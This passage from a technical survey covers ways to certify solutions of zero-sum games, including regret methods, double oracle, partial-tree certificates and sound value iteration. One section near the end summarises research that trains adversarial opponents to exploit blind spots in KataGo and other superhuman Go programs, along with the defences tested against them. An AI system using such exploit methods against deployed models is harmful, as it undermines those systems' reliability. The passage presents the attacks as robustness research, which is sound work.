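Some methods keep regret low against any opponent, which bounds the gap in advance. Multiplicative weights, a standard one, starts with equal weights on all actions. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the action's loss. For n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a regret bound of √(T ln n / 2) over T rounds. If both players use the method, the gap is at most √(2 ln n / T). Reaching a gap of 0.01 therefore takes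 at most 20,000 × ln n rounds, which is 46,052 for ten actions and 276,310 for a million.

This bound is known before the first round, holds for every game of that size, and grows very slowly with the number of actions. But it is pessimistic. In the two-by-two example, payoffs span a range of 5, so a gap of 0.01 corresponds to 0.002 on the unit scale and the bound is 346,574 rounds. Fictitious play with stored best strategies closes the gap completely in eight rounds. An error in the weight update or a payoff outside the assumed range also voids an advance bound, but a measured gap depends only on the payoffs, the two strategies and the two best responses.

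Some solvers still use a bound proved in advance to decide when to stop. The method in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) keeps a running sum and stops once the sum passes a threshold proportional to 1/ε, at which point a lemma guarantees the accuracy. The guarantee holds if the program meets the lemma's conditions. Stopping this way also saves work, because measuring a gap takes two products of the matrix with a strategy, and the method aims to use fewer of these products.

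### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker programs use methods based on regret matching. Each player keeps a regret total for every action and plays the actions with positive totals with probability proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, the player plays every action with equal probability. The first four rounds on the example matrix go as follows, with the regret totals after each round.

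| Round | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1's totals | Player 2's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2, −3/2 | −2, 2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/2, 3/2 | −6, 2 |
| 4 | (1/4, 3/4) | (0, 1) | −7/4, 9/4 | −4, 2 |

The players' largest totals are 9/4 and 2, so the gap of the average strategies is (9/4 + 2)/4 = 17/16. Computing the bounds directly from the averages, (11/16, 5/16) and (1/4, 3/4), gives L = −1/16 and U = 1, and so the same gap. The round-four strategies alone have a gap of 11/4. The regret argument applies only to the averages, and in many games the current strategies keep cycling while the averages converge.

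Counterfactual regret minimisation applies regret matching separately at every information set of a game tree. In each round the program walks through the tree and computes the average payoff of each action at each information set, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play there. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, so situations that the player currently avoids still get updates. If chance and the opponent allow a situation with probability 0.2, and calling would earn 3 there while the current mix earns 2, the regret total for calling rises by 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2. The player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum, over that player's information sets, of the largest positive total at each. If all these totals grow slowly, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

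To average a player's strategies across rounds in a game tree, the program must weight each round's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. Suppose that in round one a player raises and plans to fold if the opponent raises back, and in round two the player never raises but would call in that later situation. An unweighted average at the later information set would fold half the time. But a player who picks one of the two plans at random reaches that set only with the first plan, and so always folds there.

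The certificate consists of these average strategies. To find L and U, the program computes a best response to each, which takes one pass through the tree per player. This requires about as much computation as a round of the solver, so measuring the gap every hundredth round adds very little.

CFR+, the variant used to solve limit hold'em in 2015, resets every negative total to zero after each update, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In the table above, player 2's total for column 1 falls to −6 in round three, so column 1 would have to regain six points before player 2 used it again. With the reset, player 2 can return to it as soon as it does well.

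CFR+ also alternates the updates, so player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just produced. The two regrets are therefore measured over slightly different sequences of play, and the payoffs no longer cancel exactly. T times the gap equals the sum of the two regrets, minus the total amount by which player 1's updates improved its payoff against player 2's current strategy. Since those improvements are never negative, the gap is at most the sum of the average regrets, and usually less.

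In practice, alternation often makes a solver ten to a hundred times faster, and nobody has fully explained why. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) tested the popular idea that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a good prediction of the next move. They compared alternation with a method that used the same information for only one move and then discarded it. On a family of two-by-two games, that method's final gaps were 5 to 154 times larger than alternation's. Three other standard explanations also failed on 47 matrix games and three small tree games.

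### The double oracle method

When a game has too many strategies to list, the double oracle method works with a small pool of them for each player. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the strategies in their pool. This is a small matrix game, and linear programming solves it exactly.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's restricted-game strategy, searching the whole game.
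3. Set U to the payoff of player 1's best response and L to the payoff that player 2's best response allows. Stop if U − L is at most ε.
4. Otherwise add the best responses to the pools and repeat.

The certificate uses the equilibrium of the current restricted game, with no averaging. Checking it takes no extra computation, since the method already needs the best responses. On the example matrix, starting with only row 1 and column 1, the gap is 4. The best response to row 1 is column 2, and adding it makes the restricted equilibrium row 1 against column 2, with a gap of 3. Player 1 then adds row 2, which completes the matrix, and the gap drops to 0.

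In a finite game the method always terminates. If both best responses are already in the pools, neither player can gain by leaving the restricted equilibrium, so the gap is zero. Otherwise at least one pool grows, and there are only finitely many strategies to add.

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to games where each player picks a point from a closed and bounded set and the payoff varies continuously. For any ε above zero, the algorithm still stops after finitely many iterations, with strategies that mix finitely many points. For ε = 0 it may run forever, though some subsequence of its strategies converges to an equilibrium. The paper also notes that the gap can increase between iterations, even in finite games, so here too it is worth storing the best strategy found so far for each player.

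In one of their test games, both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and player 1 receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. If player 1 picks 0.2, the payoff is −0.08 − 0.4y², which is never below −0.48. If player 2 picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 otherwise, the average payoff is 0.8x − 2x² − 0.56, which is never above −0.48. So the value is −0.48 and both strategies are optimal. Their program found best responses in this game by testing evenly spaced points, which can miss a maximum between two points and make U slightly too low. The payoff here changes by at most 11 per unit of x. With points 0.001 apart, the maximum is at most 0.0005 from a tested point, so adding 0.0055 to U makes it a valid upper bound.

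Double oracle's guarantee of finite termination is weak if the number of strategies is enormous. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a simple game in which the algorithm is very slow. Both players name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one, and a tie scores 0. The only equilibrium is for both to name n − 1.

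If both pools start with just 0, each iteration adds only the next number, first 1, then 2, then 3. The players can enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits, so a game with 20 steps has 1,048,576 numbers to work through. Lucky tie-breaking doesn't help much because the choices at each iteration are unique, and a random start skips only some of the numbers.

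The same game shows why the gap is the right quantity to test. The restricted game has value 0 in every iteration, the same as the full game. But until the last number enters the pools, either player could win 2 by going one higher, so the gap stays at 4. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), most double oracle programs instead stop when the restricted game's value changes by less than some threshold between iterations. In the number game, that rule would stop at the second iteration, with strategies that lose 2 to a best response.

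Solvers can sometimes find an approximate equilibrium quickly even when finding an exact one is slow. Suppose player 1 chooses a string of k binary digits, player 2 tries to guess it, and the loser pays the winner 1. The exact equilibrium mixes all 2^k strings, so the pools must include every string to reach it. With s strings in each pool, the gap is 2/s, so a gap of 0.01 takes 200 strings per pool, or about 400 iterations, however large k is.

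In practice, the method tends to need only tens or hundreds of iterations, even in very large games. It does best when some equilibrium mixes few strategies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves a limit on the number of iterations for a variant that explores more candidate strategies before adding one. If the equilibrium mixes S strategies and best responses are exact, this limit approaches 2 + 2S as the exploration grows. For game trees, other variants pool individual moves instead of complete plans, and their number of iterations grows at most polynomially with the size of the tree.

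### Faster methods from 2025 and 2026

Since the gap is the sum of the average regrets, a method whose total regret stays below a fixed constant closes the gap at a rate of 1/T. Li and Huang report that a method in a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues achieves this in games with any number of players, by having each player predict the opponents' next moves from a smoothed record of past play. Also in 2026, Tao and Zheng proved a gap of order (log n)/T for a version of multiplicative weights adapted to alternation. If the constant is 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 with ten actions would take about 230 rounds, compared with 46,052 under the older bound.

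Fictitious play can also converge faster with well-chosen step sizes. In round t, ordinary fictitious play moves a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the best responses. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead pick the fraction that makes the gap as small as possible. This rule can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first step leads to 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if the program picks paper, no step reduces the gap. In their runs, rounding errors pushed the method past such points, so they added a small minimum step to do this deliberately. With the minimum step, the gap after T rounds shrinks at a rate of 1/T, with a constant that depends on the game. On random games with n actions, the gap was of the order of n/T.

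Other methods shrink the gap faster than any power of 1/T. The descent method of Fasoulakis and colleagues shrinks it by a constant factor per iteration. But every iteration solves a linear program, which is smaller on average than the program for the whole game, and the factor depends on a parameter that also affects the size of those programs. In their tests, with thousands of actions per player, the method ran about as fast as a leading gradient method, and often faster.

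Solvers for large game trees still mostly use counterfactual regret minimisation with the CFR+ update or its descendants. A better proven convergence rate doesn't reliably make a solver faster. Li and Huang found that methods with built-in prediction outperformed alternating updates on some games and lost to them on others, depending on the payoffs and the depth of the tree. Alternating updates outperformed simultaneous ones throughout.

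Dinh and colleagues combine regret methods with double oracle pools. Each player runs multiplicative weights on a small pool of k strategies and restarts whenever a new best response joins the pool. Their bound on the average regret replaces ln n, where n is the number of strategies in the full game, with k ln k. This is smaller only if k is tiny. With a million strategies, ln n is 13.8, and k ln k exceeds that at k = 8. The method mostly saves work per round, since the program updates k weights instead of a million, but it still has to search all the strategies in the game for each best response.

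## Can a solution be certified when the game is too large to search in full?

The gap in a two-player game depends on two best responses, each of which must take every strategy into account. Very large games have more positions than any program can visit, and some games are available only through a simulator that a program can play but not inspect. A simplified copy is easier to solve, but its bounds need not hold in the original. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm show that a program can sometimes prove a gap for the whole game after exploring only part of its tree.

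### Payoff intervals for unexplored positions

To leave a position unexplored, the method needs only a range that contains every payoff still possible from there. This range often follows from the rules. In Goofspiel, a card game in which two players bid for a series of prizes, the score can change by at most the total value of the remaining prizes. The program treats the unexplored position as a leaf with this range instead of a single payoff. Zhang and Sandholm call the explored part of the tree, with these leaves attached, a trunk of the game.

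A trunk defines two ordinary games: a low game, in which every interval takes its low end, and a high game, in which every interval takes its high end. The real payoff to player 1 beyond an unexplored leaf is never below the low end, so a strategy for player 1 guarantees at least as much in the full game as in the low game, however player 1 plays beyond the trunk. Similarly, a strategy for player 2 never concedes more in the full game than it can concede in the high game. The program therefore computes L for player 1's strategy in the low game and U for player 2's strategy in the high game. If U − L is at most ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium of the full game.

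The best certificate on a given trunk pairs an optimal strategy for player 1 in the low game with an optimal strategy for player 2 in the high game, and its gap is the difference between the two games' values. Checking it requires computing two best responses inside the trunk, which takes time proportional to the trunk's size. The checker has to trust the intervals but needs no other information about the unexplored part of the game.

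If the solver is approximate and leaves a gap of at most ε′ in each of the two games, L can be too low by up to ε′ and U too high by up to ε′, so the certified gap grows by at most 2ε′. For example, if the best possible gap on the trunk is 0.10 and ε′ = 0.01, the certified gap is at most 0.12.

### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose player 1 first chooses between two games, and player 2 sees the choice. One is the two-by-two example with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), which has value 1/2. The other is a long game that the program has not explored, with all payoffs between −2 and 1.

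In the low game, the long game is worth −2, so player 1 chooses the matrix and mixes its rows equally, which gives L = 1/2. In the high game, the long game is worth 1, so player 1 chooses it, which gives U = 1 and a gap U − L of 1/2.

Now the program explores one move of the long game. Player 2 moves first and can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or continue. The continuation is still unexplored, with payoffs between −2 and 1. In the high game, player 2 does best to end the game, so the long game is worth 0 to player 1. Player 1 therefore prefers the matrix, and U falls to 1/2. L is still 1/2, so the gap is zero and the program has solved the whole game exactly, even if the continuation holds billions of positions.

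Player 2's strategy has to come from the high game. In the low game, the unexplored leaf is worth −2 to player 1, so player 2 would continue. But continuing might really be worth 1 to player 1, and then player 1 could earn twice the game's value by choosing the long game.

### Choosing which positions to explore

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm grows the trunk step by step.

1. Start with the opening position as a single unexplored leaf.
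2. Solve the low game and the high game by linear programming. Stop if their values differ by at most ε.
3. Take player 1's strategy from the high game and player 2's from the low game. Expand every unexplored leaf that play between these two strategies can reach, and return to step 2. If it reaches none, the gap is zero.

The pair in step 3 is optimistic, since each player assumes the best about everything unexplored. The certificate uses the opposite, pessimistic pair. In the small tree, the first optimistic pair sends player 1 into the long game, so the algorithm expands that game. After that, player 1 prefers the matrix even in the high game, so play never reaches the continuation and the algorithm stops.

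Step 3 can declare the gap zero if play between the two players' optimistic strategies never reaches an unexplored leaf. Player 1's optimistic strategy guarantees a payoff of at least U in the high game, and Player 2's holds the payoff to at most L in the low game. When play reaches no such leaf, the payoff is the same in both games, so it is at least U and at most L. Since L never exceeds U, the two are equal. If play does reach unexplored leaves, the same reasoning shows that the gap is at most the sum of the widths of their intervals, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf.

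The algorithm uses linear programming because it gives strategies that put zero probability on many actions. Counterfactual regret minimisation usually puts a little probability on every action, so step 3 would expand almost everything. When there are several optimistic pairs, the linear program may return one that reaches leaves the algorithm didn't need to expand, which makes the certificate larger than necessary but still correct. In an infinite game, the algorithm can also run forever even though a finite certificate exists. Also expanding the shallowest unexplored leaf in every round prevents this.

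### How much of the tree a certificate needs

In games without chance or hidden information, such as chess, alpha-beta search has produced this kind of certificate for decades. It skips the rest of a branch once one reply shows that the branch cannot affect the result. Player 2's option to end the long game above was such a reply. A game with 10 moves at every turn and 12 turns has 10^12 lines of play. Proving what player 1 can guarantee requires checking one good move at each of player 1's six turns and all 10 replies at each of player 2's, which makes 10^6 lines. Proving the matching limit for player 2 takes another 10^6. With the best possible move ordering, alpha-beta search therefore visits only about the square root of the total number of lines.

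Games with a single simultaneous move also have small certificates, if a small error is acceptable. When each player has n actions, there is an ε-equilibrium in which each uses only on the order of log n/ε² of them, and the certificate can leave out combinations in which both players use other actions. An exact certificate may still need the whole payoff matrix, because in some games every equilibrium uses every action.

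Zhang and Sandholm computed exact certificates for several games that combine hidden information with many moves. In the table, a position counts as needed if play could reach it while at least one player follows the certified strategy.

| Game | Positions | Explored | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes, player 2 sees each bid | 2,006,323 | 21,948 (1.1%) | 4,438 (0.2%) |
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 266,756 (13.3%) | 171,343 (8.5%) |
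| Goofspiel, 5 prizes in random order, hidden bids | 8,530,656 | 1,854,858 (21.7%) | 1,388,172 (16.3%) |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 26,306 (13.3%) | 12,923 (6.5%) |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 337,312 (9.4%) | 105,769 (3.0%) |

The explored share fell as the games grew, but at very different rates. In the open version of Goofspiel, it dropped from 12.3% with four prizes to 1.1% with six. With the prizes in random order, it fell only from 29.0% with three prizes to 21.7% with five. Chance events add positions that every strategy has to cover.

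An ordinary solver could handle the Goofspiel games in full, so they show how small a certificate can be but not that the method can solve games that other solvers can't. Leduc poker is stronger evidence because this version allows unlimited raises, which makes the tree infinite. The counts in the table are for a tree cut off after 12 consecutive raises. The algorithm had no such cap, but it solved the infinite game exactly without expanding any position beyond 12 consecutive raises. Because unexplored leaves in this game can have infinite payoffs, the program omits moves that would expose a player to an infinite loss, solves what remains, and then gives the opponent a vanishingly small probability of punishing those moves.

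Certificates are not always small, however. Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample is matching pennies played for T rounds, each worth 1/T. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 learns nothing. Player 2 can exploit any pattern in player 1's choices, so player 1 must stay close to random in every round, regardless of earlier choices. Player 1 therefore uses nearly all possible sequences, and player 2 can answer each of them in any way. If the tree has N endings, a certificate with allowed error ε must contain at least about N^(1 − cε) positions for some constant c. As ε shrinks, the exponent approaches 1, compared with 1/2 for alpha-beta search.

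A small certificate can also be hard to find, since finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even approximately. Zhang and Sandholm prove this by a reduction from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. In their game, player 2 can leave at once for a small loss. Otherwise, player 1 secretly picks a set from the list, player 2 names an element, and player 1 wins 1 if the set contains it. To prove that player 2 should leave, a certificate must include enough of player 1's sets to cover all the elements, so the smallest certificate gives the smallest cover.

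A program that can only probe the game can need exponentially many attempts to find even a short certificate. Suppose player 1 wins by entering a secret string of n binary digits, and after any other string player 2 chooses who wins. The certificate is one path of n moves, but finding it takes on the order of 2^n attempts, or about a billion for n = 30.

### Chance moves known only from samples

If a simulator deals cards without revealing the odds, the program has to estimate them, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Zhang and Sandholm calculate how many samples are enough to estimate the payoff of every pair of strategies on the trunk to within η. Each bound can then be off by η, which adds 2η to the gap. With the earlier gap of 0.12 and η = 0.03, the total is 0.18. The number of samples grows as 1/η² and depends on the trunk, not on the size of the full game. But the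 program should in principle draw new samples every time the trunk changes.

That method also needs a simulator that can jump to any position, and an exact solution of both games in every round. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, drop both requirements. Their program plays the game from the start, over and over, and adds the positions it passes to the trunk. At each chance event it records how often each outcome occurs, and it widens the payoff bounds there, in both directions, by the range of payoffs still possible times

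r = √((k ln 2 + ln(2Ct²)) / 2s).

Here t is the number of games played, s is the number that passed through this chance event, k is the number of outcomes and C is the number of chance events on the trunk. For a single coin flip at the start of the game, r is 0.089 after 1,000 games and 0.011 after 100,000. All the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t², so after 1,000 games the chance that any of them fails is at most two in a million.

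The program plays its optimistic pair in each new game, and after t games the best gap it can prove has shrunk as 1/√t, up to a logarithmic factor. The paper proves that no method with the same guarantees can do better. A second version replaces the linear programs with one step of regret minimisation per game, which takes much less computation, but its provable gap can jump back up when a strategy depends on positions that the program has rarely visited. If the program feeds the regret minimiser noisy samples of the bounds, the true gap still closes but the provable gap may not.

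In tests on a Goofspiel game with 54,421 positions and a Leduc game with 166,366, every version proved a nontrivial gap after fewer plays than the tree has positions. A gap counts as nontrivial if it is smaller than the full range of payoffs, which is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc, so this is a weak requirement. Standard sampling methods for poker prove no useful gap in this setting unless a program searches the full tree for best responses.

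### Giving the opponent extra information

Sometimes a strategy already exists, and the task is to bound how much a perfect opponent could win against it. Finding that opponent's best response is a planning problem for one player, but it can still be too large to solve. A program then has to replace the best response with an easier approximation, which gives a valid upper bound only if it never underestimates the opponent's winnings.

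Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, give a two-stage game with value 5. They fix a strategy for player 2 that mixes its two opening columns with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Against it, player 1 can earn at most 4.4 after opening with row 1 and 5.6 after opening with row 2, so the upper bound U is 5.6. A search that found only row 1 would give 4.4, which is below the game's value and so not a valid upper bound.

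Haugh and Wang get a valid bound by letting the opponent, player 1, see the outcomes of random events in advance, which the rules don't allow. Player 1 can ignore this information, so player 1's best result with it is at least as good as without it.

The bound can be very loose. In the two-by-two example, suppose player 2 plays the columns with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which holds player 1 to an expected payoff of at most 0.60. If player 1 could see the column before choosing a row, player 1 would earn 3 against column 1 and 2 against column 2, an average of 2.4.

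To tighten the bound, the method penalizes player 1 for using the information. The penalty for a row is its estimated payoff against the column that player 1 has seen, minus its estimated average payoff over both columns. The penalty averages to zero for a player who ignores the information, so every ordinary strategy earns as much as before, and the bound stays valid however poor the estimates are. With exact estimates, the penalty cancels the whole advantage and the bound is exactly 0.60. If the program estimates that row 1 earns 2 against column 1 when it really earns 3, the bound is 0.72.

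In their example, Haugh and Wang used rough estimates and averaged 10,000 simulated draws to get an upper bound of 5.82, compared with the exact 5.6. The average has a standard error of 0.02, so a cautious user would add a margin and report perhaps 5.88.

Haugh and Wang's second example is a game in which a manufacturer dumps waste at one of ten sites each night, an inspector visits one site, and the manufacturer goes out of business when caught two nights in a row. When both players chose sites at random, the bounds on the number of nights in business were 128.8 and 365.5. After two rounds of improving both the strategies and the penalties, the bounds were very close together. Haugh and Wang chose games that they could also solve exactly, to check the method. In a game too large to solve exactly, the tightness of the bounds would depend on how good the estimates are.

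### Trained opponents and the Go programs

A program can also train an opponent to beat a fixed strategy. No opponent can win more on average than a best response, so the trained opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on how exploitable the strategy is. High winnings prove a weakness, but the strategy may still be weak when they are low, because the training may have failed.

Exact best responses cannot be computed in Go. With the usual rough estimates of 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, even the square root of the number of lines of play is about 10^180. The evidence for the strength of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, came from its results against other players, which put it far above any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at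 superhuman settings. If the players take each colour equally often, Go is symmetric and its value is a 50% score, so a strategy that wins at most 3% of its games against some opponent falls at least 47 percentage points short of the value.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and during its search it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group and then to capture the ring. KataGo misjudges the safety of such rings, which amateurs easily learn to defend. The same attack worked on several other strong Go programs.

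Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun to start a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program. Attacks usually get harder as the defender searches more per move, and about 64 search steps per move are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

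| Defended program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The defences therefore made attacks harder, but each one still lost often to an attacker trained against it. One new attacker, which did not use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of its games against a KataGo that searched 512 steps per move.

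The nine-round experiment shows that a failed attack can be misleading evidence that a defender is safe. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did poorly against the defender of its own round, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier defenders even when they searched a great deal. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had got stuck during training. They also trained a separate attacker against the final defender. It won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 steps per move and only 4% at 4,096 steps. The ninth attacker won 42% against the same defender at 65,536 steps, although the 4% result alone might have suggested that the defender was nearly safe.

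People can use these attacks too. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert reproduced several of them against the defended programs, including the one against the transformer. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports a similar claim by the professional Ke Jie, winner of eight major titles. He said in a 2026 livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by copying the chaotic play of weak attack programs, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is an informal claim, not a controlled test.

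KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the analysis is significantly stronger at nearly the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. But that is an improvement in typical play, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost 78% of its games to an attacker even though it played at the level of top professionals.

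## When is it safe to stop in games that move between states?

When play can move between states forever, a program cannot work backwards from the end of a game tree. If both players always see the current state, the program can instead estimate each state's value and improve all the estimates together.

### Value iteration with discounting

Value iteration, the standard method, can start with an estimate of 0 for every state. In each round it builds a payoff matrix for every state. The entry for a pair of actions is the payment they produce now, plus γ times the average estimate of the states they may lead to. The value of this matrix becomes the state's new estimate. If the players repeat the example matrix forever with γ = 0.9, each round adds 0.9 times the current estimate to every original entry, so the new estimate is the example matrix's value, 0.5, plus 0.9 times the current estimate.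 The estimates are 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on, approaching the true value of 5.

Many solvers stop when the estimates barely change from one round to the next. In this example, the estimate after ten rounds is 3.26 and the last change was 0.19, but the error is much larger than that change. With discounting, however, the change gives an upper bound on the error.

1. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d in every state. The entries of the matrices built from them then differ by at most γd.
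2. A mix that guarantees w in one matrix guarantees at least w − γd in the other, so the values of the two matrices also differ by at most γd.
3. If the largest change in the last round was d, the next change is therefore at most γd, the one after that at most γ²d, and so on.
4. All the changes still to come add up to at most γd + γ²d + γ³d + ... = d × γ/(1 − γ).

The error is therefore at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. For γ = 0.9 the factor is 9, and in the example nine times the last change is 1.74, exactly the distance from 3.26 to 5. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so a change of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.099. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001, the solver must continue until the change is about 0.00001.

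The same argument also bounds what the players' strategies guarantee. Suppose each player uses, in every state, an optimal mix for the last matrix the solver built there. The four steps still hold when one player's mixes are fixed, so player 1 guarantees at least the final estimate minus 0.099, and player 2 concedes at most the final estimate plus 0.099. The gap between these two guarantees is at most 0.198.

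### Why small changes prove nothing without discounting

The factor γ/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and many games have no discounting. In a reachability game, player 1 tries to reach a goal state and player 2 tries to prevent it. Player 1 earns 1 for reaching the goal, however late, and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal when both play well. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. In *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) point out that the estimate after k rounds is the value of a game in which player 1 has only k moves to reach the goal. The estimates therefore approach the true values from below.

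Suppose each move from some state reaches the goal with probability one in a million and otherwise returns to the same state. Play reaches the goal eventually, so the true value is 1. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.000001. A solver that stops when no estimate moves by more than 0.00001 stops after that round and reports 0.000001. The estimate would have reached 0.632 after a million rounds and come within 0.01 of the true value after 4.6 million.

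The error in this game is always 999,999 times the last change, but that factor may not hold in another game, and in some games no fixed factor works. In Everett's penny game, for example, player 1 guesses again after a wrong guess of tails, and the estimate after t rounds is t/(t + 1). The last change is then 1/(t(t + 1)) and the remaining error is 1/(t + 1), which is t times as large.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) traces the problem to the estimates approaching the value from one side only, which gives no indication of how far they still have to go. The unsound rule was nevertheless widely used. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tools of the time stopped when two successive approximations were close, and could return arbitrarily wrong results. One of these tools is PRISM, which engineers use to check the reliability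 of systems with random behaviour.

Two older ways to get a guarantee are both impractical. When the players take turns, so that only one of them has a choice in each state, a solver can run for a number of rounds exponential in the size of the game and then round the estimates to the exact values. It can also give every move a tiny added probability of losing, which works like discounting. But *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) notes that in a game with only 27 states, this probability must be too small for standard computer arithmetic to handle.

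### Iterating from above as well

A better repair is to compute a second set of estimates from above. These start at 0 in the states from which player 2 can surely keep player 1 away from the goal and at 1 everywhere else, and the solver applies the same update to them. Raising the entries of a matrix never lowers its value, so estimates that start at or above the true values stay at or above them. Each state then has a lower bound L and an upper bound U on its value, and the solver stops when U − L is at most ε in the starting state. If it only has to report the value to within ε, it can stop at a gap of 2ε and report the midpoint.

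In the one-in-a-million game, U is 1 from the start, and the solver takes 4.6 million rounds to bring L within 0.01 of U. This is slow, but the answer is correct. For single-player problems, *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives a correctness proof of this method, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle.

A solver can sometimes stop much sooner. Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger (2024), in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, consider a state that leads to the goal with probability 0.01, to a losing state with probability 0.01, and back to itself with probability 0.98. The ordinary two-sided method takes 682 iterations to reach a precision of one in a million, because each iteration shrinks the gap between the bounds by only 2%. Their method needs only one iteration because it sums the repeated attempts as a geometric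 series, which gives the chance of ever reaching the goal as 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5. With several undecided states, the method computes this ratio for each one, and the smallest and largest ratios bound the values of all of them.

### Where the upper bound gets stuck

The upper bound may also never decrease. Eisentraut and colleagues give a small one-player example. From state s, the only move is to state t. From t, player 1 can go back to s or take a gamble that reaches the goal, loses for good or returns to t, each with probability 1/3. Repeating the gamble wins half the time, so both states are worth 0.5.

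The upper bounds start at 1. In t, the gamble gives a bound of 1/3 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, but going back to s gives 1, so the bound for t stays at 1. The update sets the bound for s to the bound for t, so it also stays at 1. Because each bound depends on the other, both stay too high in every round, even though a player who moves between the two states forever never reaches the goal. The update leaves any number from 0.5 to 1 unchanged if both states have it as their bound.

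The states s and t form an end component, a set of states where play can stay forever if both players' choices allow it. With only one player, the solution is to merge the component's states into one and delete the moves that stay inside it. Here, that leaves only the gamble. The lower bounds then run 0, 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and the upper bounds 1, 2/3, 5/9, 14/27, so both converge to 1/2.

### Lowering the bound when players take turns

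Merging can fail when there are two players, because the states of an end component may have different values. Suppose player 2 moves in state p and can go to q or r. Player 1 moves in q and r and can return to p from either. Player 1 can also leave q by a gamble that wins with probability 0.3, or r by one that wins with probability 0.6. Player 2 will always choose q, so p and q have value 0.3, while r has value 0.6. Merging all three states would give p and q the wrong value. Merging only p and q would be correct, but in a larger game the solver has only bounds on each exit's value. If the two exits have the same value, the bounds may never show which states to merge.

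Kelmendi and colleagues lower the upper bounds without changing the game, an operation they call deflating. For an end component, the solver finds the best exit, the highest upper bound among player 1's actions that may lead outside it. It then lowers any higher upper bound in the component to that number. In the example, the best exit from the three states is 0.6, so all three bounds drop to 0.6. Play can also circle between p and q alone, where player 1's best exit is 0.3, so their bounds drop to 0.3.

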